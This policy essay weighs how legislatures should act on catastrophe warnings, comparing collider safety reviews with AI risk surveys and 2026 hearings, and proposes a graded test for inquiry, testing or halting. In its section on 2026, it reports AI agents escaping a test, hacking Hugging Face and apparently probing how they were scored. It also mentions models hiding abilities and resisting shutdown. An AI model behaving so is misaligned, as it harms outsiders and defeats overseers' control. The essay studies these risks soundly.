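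Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the first paper. He said his conclusions did not depend on the particular mathematics he had chosen. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate model used the same kind of formula for people's welfare. If the formula could produce extreme results, Nordhaus's more moderate results were fragile too.

Nordhaus argued that a terrible outcome should affect a decision only if the decision can change how likely or how bad it is. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is no argument for an asteroid programme. In the same way, the size of an AI catastrophe is no argument for a law that would not make one less likely. Nordhaus still ended by naming "robotic enslavement", along with asteroids and financial meltdowns, among the possibilities that justify careful attention.

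### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Physicists had to decide how much reassurance the public was owed about an experiment that might conceivably destroy the Earth.

The most discussed fear concerned strange matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. Some physicists had suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If the collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, the lump would attract nearby nuclei and convert them, and it might keep growing until it consumed the planet. People also worried that collisions might create a black hole, or might shift empty space into a lower energy state, starting a bubble of destruction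 that would expand at the speed of light.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but that his comments set off a surge of press inquiries. Brookhaven asked a panel of four physicists, Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, to examine the question. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all the proposed mechanisms and that there was no reason to delay.

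Strange matter is poorly understood, so the panel also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can produce. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, looked at exploding stars. If natural collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The group calculated from this that the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million.

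The CERN physicists' reassurance is more persuasive because CERN competed with Brookhaven and they might have gained from a delay there. But CERN was planning similar experiments and stood to benefit if the public thought they were safe.

### What 1 in 50 million means

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thought his colleagues had misunderstood their own number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

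2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120.

The CERN result therefore allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that the government would never have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The head of the CERN group told New Scientist that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd".

The figure of 120 is based on the CERN group's upper bound for the risk, so the true risk could be much lower. Kent accepted that it was zero if physicists' theories were right. But he objected that the group had presented the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, so he asked whether anyone would accept a risk as large as the bound allowed.

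Some of the reassurances were plainly wrong. The CERN group said its result showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, repeated over 50 million decades, adds up to one expected catastrophe. The first version of Brookhaven's report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, the panel removed such remarks and based its case on theory. Kent found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

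He also compared the collider with British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the yearly risk of killing about five people to one in a million. By the same standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent admitted that this limit might rule out useful experiments, and that a fair comparison would also count the benefits of the research. His main recommendation was that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that the review should include experts with no stake in it. A companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that someone should be assigned to attack the case for safety.

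Kent found no evidence that RHIC was dangerous, but he showed that capable scientists can get the physics right and still be careless about the risk. That is a good reason to ask outsiders to read a safety report.

### Black holes and judges

The argument resumed in 2008, when CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring that would reach seven times the energy of its nearest rival. Some theories with extra dimensions implied that the collider might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s, but nobody had observed one evaporating.

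In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if Hawking were wrong that tiny black holes decay. Their case for safety had three parts. Several physical theories imply that such black holes do decay. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured charged ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were stable and neutral, cosmic rays would make them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have consumed those stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds.

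The paper gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It objects that so small a number means little, because the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong must be far larger.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. The machine belonged to a European organisation, and the American government had paid for only a small part of it. Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case* that such obstacles had kept every lawsuit of this kind from reaching the question of whether the collider was safe.

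Eric Johnson, a law professor, asked what a judge could do if a case did get that far. A judge who is asked to halt something until a trial normally weighs the likely harm on each side, but the end of the world would outweigh any harm on the other side. Expert witnesses would not solve the problem, because every physicist who understood the question either had a career to protect or feared a black hole. About half of the world's particle physicists did research at CERN.

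Johnson suggested that courts instead examine whether the theory behind the safety argument might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether the people responsible had been credulous or negligent, and whether they were biased. The last two questions require little physics, since a judge can find out who chose the reviewers, who employed them and whether anyone had tried to prove them wrong.

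Germany's constitutional court came closer to an answer in February 2010, when it rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the government to act against the LHC. The court said that a complainant must explain how the experiment could cause the feared disaster, however large, and that general distrust of physics is not enough. This is a sensible minimum. It would rule out the magical mugger's threat, but not the physicists' own worries about strangelets, which came with a detailed mechanism.

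The LHC has run for years and has found the Higgs boson but no black holes. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) have already repeated the safety analysis for a much more powerful collider that nobody has built, which is the kind of early start Kent had asked for.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Three researchers at Oxford turned the doubt about very small numbers into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

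P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe. The risk if the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total, and the risk if it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The reader should therefore put the total risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake.

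One flawed argument in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. In a 1954 nuclear test, American weapons designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The collider reviews were also flawed, because they did not consider that only survivors can examine the evidence. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They repaired the argument using the Earth's age. In a universe where such accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier than ours. They calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the reviews' conclusion held, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

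Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Even then, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted more work on the question.

This last demand seems too strict. A mistake in the safety argument alone would not create a danger. For the Earth to be at risk, the LHC would have to be able to make black holes, which would have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly, while old white dwarfs escaped the same fate. Several partly separate arguments would have to fail together. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach. They also pointed out that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but nobody knows how, so not dropping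 it seems just as dangerous. A warning therefore needs a plausible mechanism before the formula gives anyone a reason to act on it.

The formula also lowers extreme predictions of disaster. An argument might conclude that advanced AI is 99 percent likely to kill everyone. If a reader thinks the argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 2 percent, the formula gives a risk of about 31 percent, which is still enormous but far below 99 percent.

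### How likely AI experts think a catastrophe is

AI experts commonly give probabilities of catastrophe more than a million times the collider bound. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some were instead asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The higher median makes little sense, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI might cause the outcome.

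A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower figures. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. The organisers also questioned members of the public, who typically gave answers thousands of times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage and given examples of rare events.

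Neither exercise reflects what happened in 2026, and some insiders are now far more worried than the median respondent was. WPXI reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI's future had a one-in-four chance of going "really, really badly". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his shares, to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly agreed with him. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

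The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that all these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of estimating a risk. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what AI will do. The third is personal judgement, which they described as feelings dressed up as numbers. They added that a good record on other questions does little to help, because forecasters earn it on events that happen fairly often. Someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 will barely lose any points.

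They concluded that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection with the case of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Managers often have to use rough expert judgement, because doing nothing also has consequences. The paper adds that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI, since the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

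The Challenger engineers, however, could point to damaged seals, while a percentage from a survey comes with no such evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a legislature cannot learn from the surveys whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 10 percent, and so cannot use them to decide how large a sacrifice is worth making to avoid it. The surveys do show that many people who know the field take the danger seriously, but a legislator has to look at their reasons to judge whether they are right.

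### "I don't know"

At a hearing on AI on October 5, 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked company representatives to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said that she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said, according to KSAT. She added that developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called Dwyer's response "flippant at best".

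Dwyer's answer was better than it sounded, because she could not have given a reliable figure and she proposed a standard that requires developers to demonstrate safety instead of waiting for critics to demonstrate danger. The collider physicists roughly met that standard by publishing arguments that a hostile expert could check, and Kent found faults in them. By the same standard, the Council should next have asked where OpenAI had published its safety case for the models it was already training.

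Menin was also right that the size of the risk matters. All three of Dwyer's figures may be unacceptable, but a 20 percent risk would justify a much more expensive response than a 1 percent risk. Dugan reports that Menin also asked about a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible. A company that intends to trade risks against benefits needs at least a rough idea of how large the risks are.

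### What the AI agents did in 2026

Some events now support warnings about AI. In the July escape, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dugan writes that afterward there were repeated disclosures about agents from OpenAI and other companies.

These incidents show that AI agents sometimes pursue a task by means nobody authorised, including crimes against outsiders. They also show that large numbers of agents can cooperate in doing so, and that the developer may be slow to notice. Several earlier arguments for complacency no longer hold, such as the claims that an AI system cannot leave its test environment or would need a human to direct an attack.

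The incidents do not show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm anyone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. The incidents also do not show that an AI system could kill large numbers of people or survive a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them.

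People can agree about every detail of the incidents and still disagree about how much they should change estimates of the risk. Suppose a legislator had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. If she thinks incidents like these were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, her estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. If she thinks they were just as likely in both worlds, because any new technology has problems at first, it should stay at 5 percent.

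There may also be incidents the public has not heard about. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer told the Council that she did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns.

### A graded test

A legislature could combine these arguments into a test for deciding how far to act on a warning. None of the writers discussed here has proposed the version below. It consists of five questions, whose answers must be stronger for more burdensome measures but don't have to be probabilities.

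| | Inquiry | Compulsory testing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stated mechanism? | Experts can follow it and cannot quickly refute it | Testers can check some of its steps | Evidence supports its main steps |
| Do independent experts support the warning? | At least a few think it deserves an answer | A substantial minority | Most of those who have examined the evidence |
| Are there early signs? | Not required | Required, unless there would be little time to react | Required, and close to the feared harm |
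| Would the harm be irreversible? | Possibly | Probably, if the mechanism works | Almost certainly, if the mechanism works |
| Would there be little time to react? | Not required | Required, unless there are early signs | Required |

A warning needs little credibility to justify an inquiry, because asking questions takes few resources and may produce the missing evidence. This standard still excludes the mugger, who offers no mechanism for his threat, and so resembles Gardiner's rule that only realistic outcomes count. A warning needs the most credibility to justify a halt, because a halt can do great harm if the warning is false. Supporters of a halt should also show that it would make the catastrophe less likely, as Nordhaus's point about asteroids implies.

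Independent experts are people who would not gain from the measure and do not work for the companies it would affect. Insiders such as Coxon can provide valuable evidence, especially when speaking out costs them money, but someone outside the company should check it.

The colliders warranted an inquiry but nothing stronger. The mechanisms were clear, and any harm would have been total and probably too fast to stop. But hardly any independent physicists thought a disaster was a real possibility, and the evidence from the Moon and the stars counted against it. The reviews were the right response, but they should have included people with less stake in the result.

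AI meets the bar for compulsory testing. In the danger usually described, developers build a system more capable than people, and it pursues a goal they did not intend and resists their attempts to stop it. Testers can look for unintended goals and resistance. Hinton, Russell and many other independent experts take the danger seriously, and the agents' behaviour in 2026 counts as an early sign. If a system took control from people permanently, nobody could reverse the result.

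The case for halting all frontier development is not yet strong enough. Experts remain divided, and no incident has come close to a permanent loss of control. It is also uncertain how much time there would be to react, since OpenAI was slow to discover the July breach but then stopped it.

A narrower halt needs less evidence because it holds up less work. In a 1974 letter, biologists asked colleagues to defer only two kinds of genetic engineering experiment, though they had seen no accident. Similarly, if agents escaped from a training run, a regulator could reasonably stop that one run until the developer explained how they got out.

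Someone who expects AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win will object that early signs may never appear. This objection is serious, and the test answers only part of it. A lack of early signs should count against a warning only if capable people have looked, with full access to the models and records. If nobody has looked, the lack of signs is a reason to start an inquiry.

The case for a general halt would be much stronger if independent testers showed, for example, that several companies' models hide their abilities during tests or keep working against their operators after being ordered to stop. The case would weaken if developers published detailed arguments that their models were controllable, and well-funded critics failed to refute them after a year of trying.
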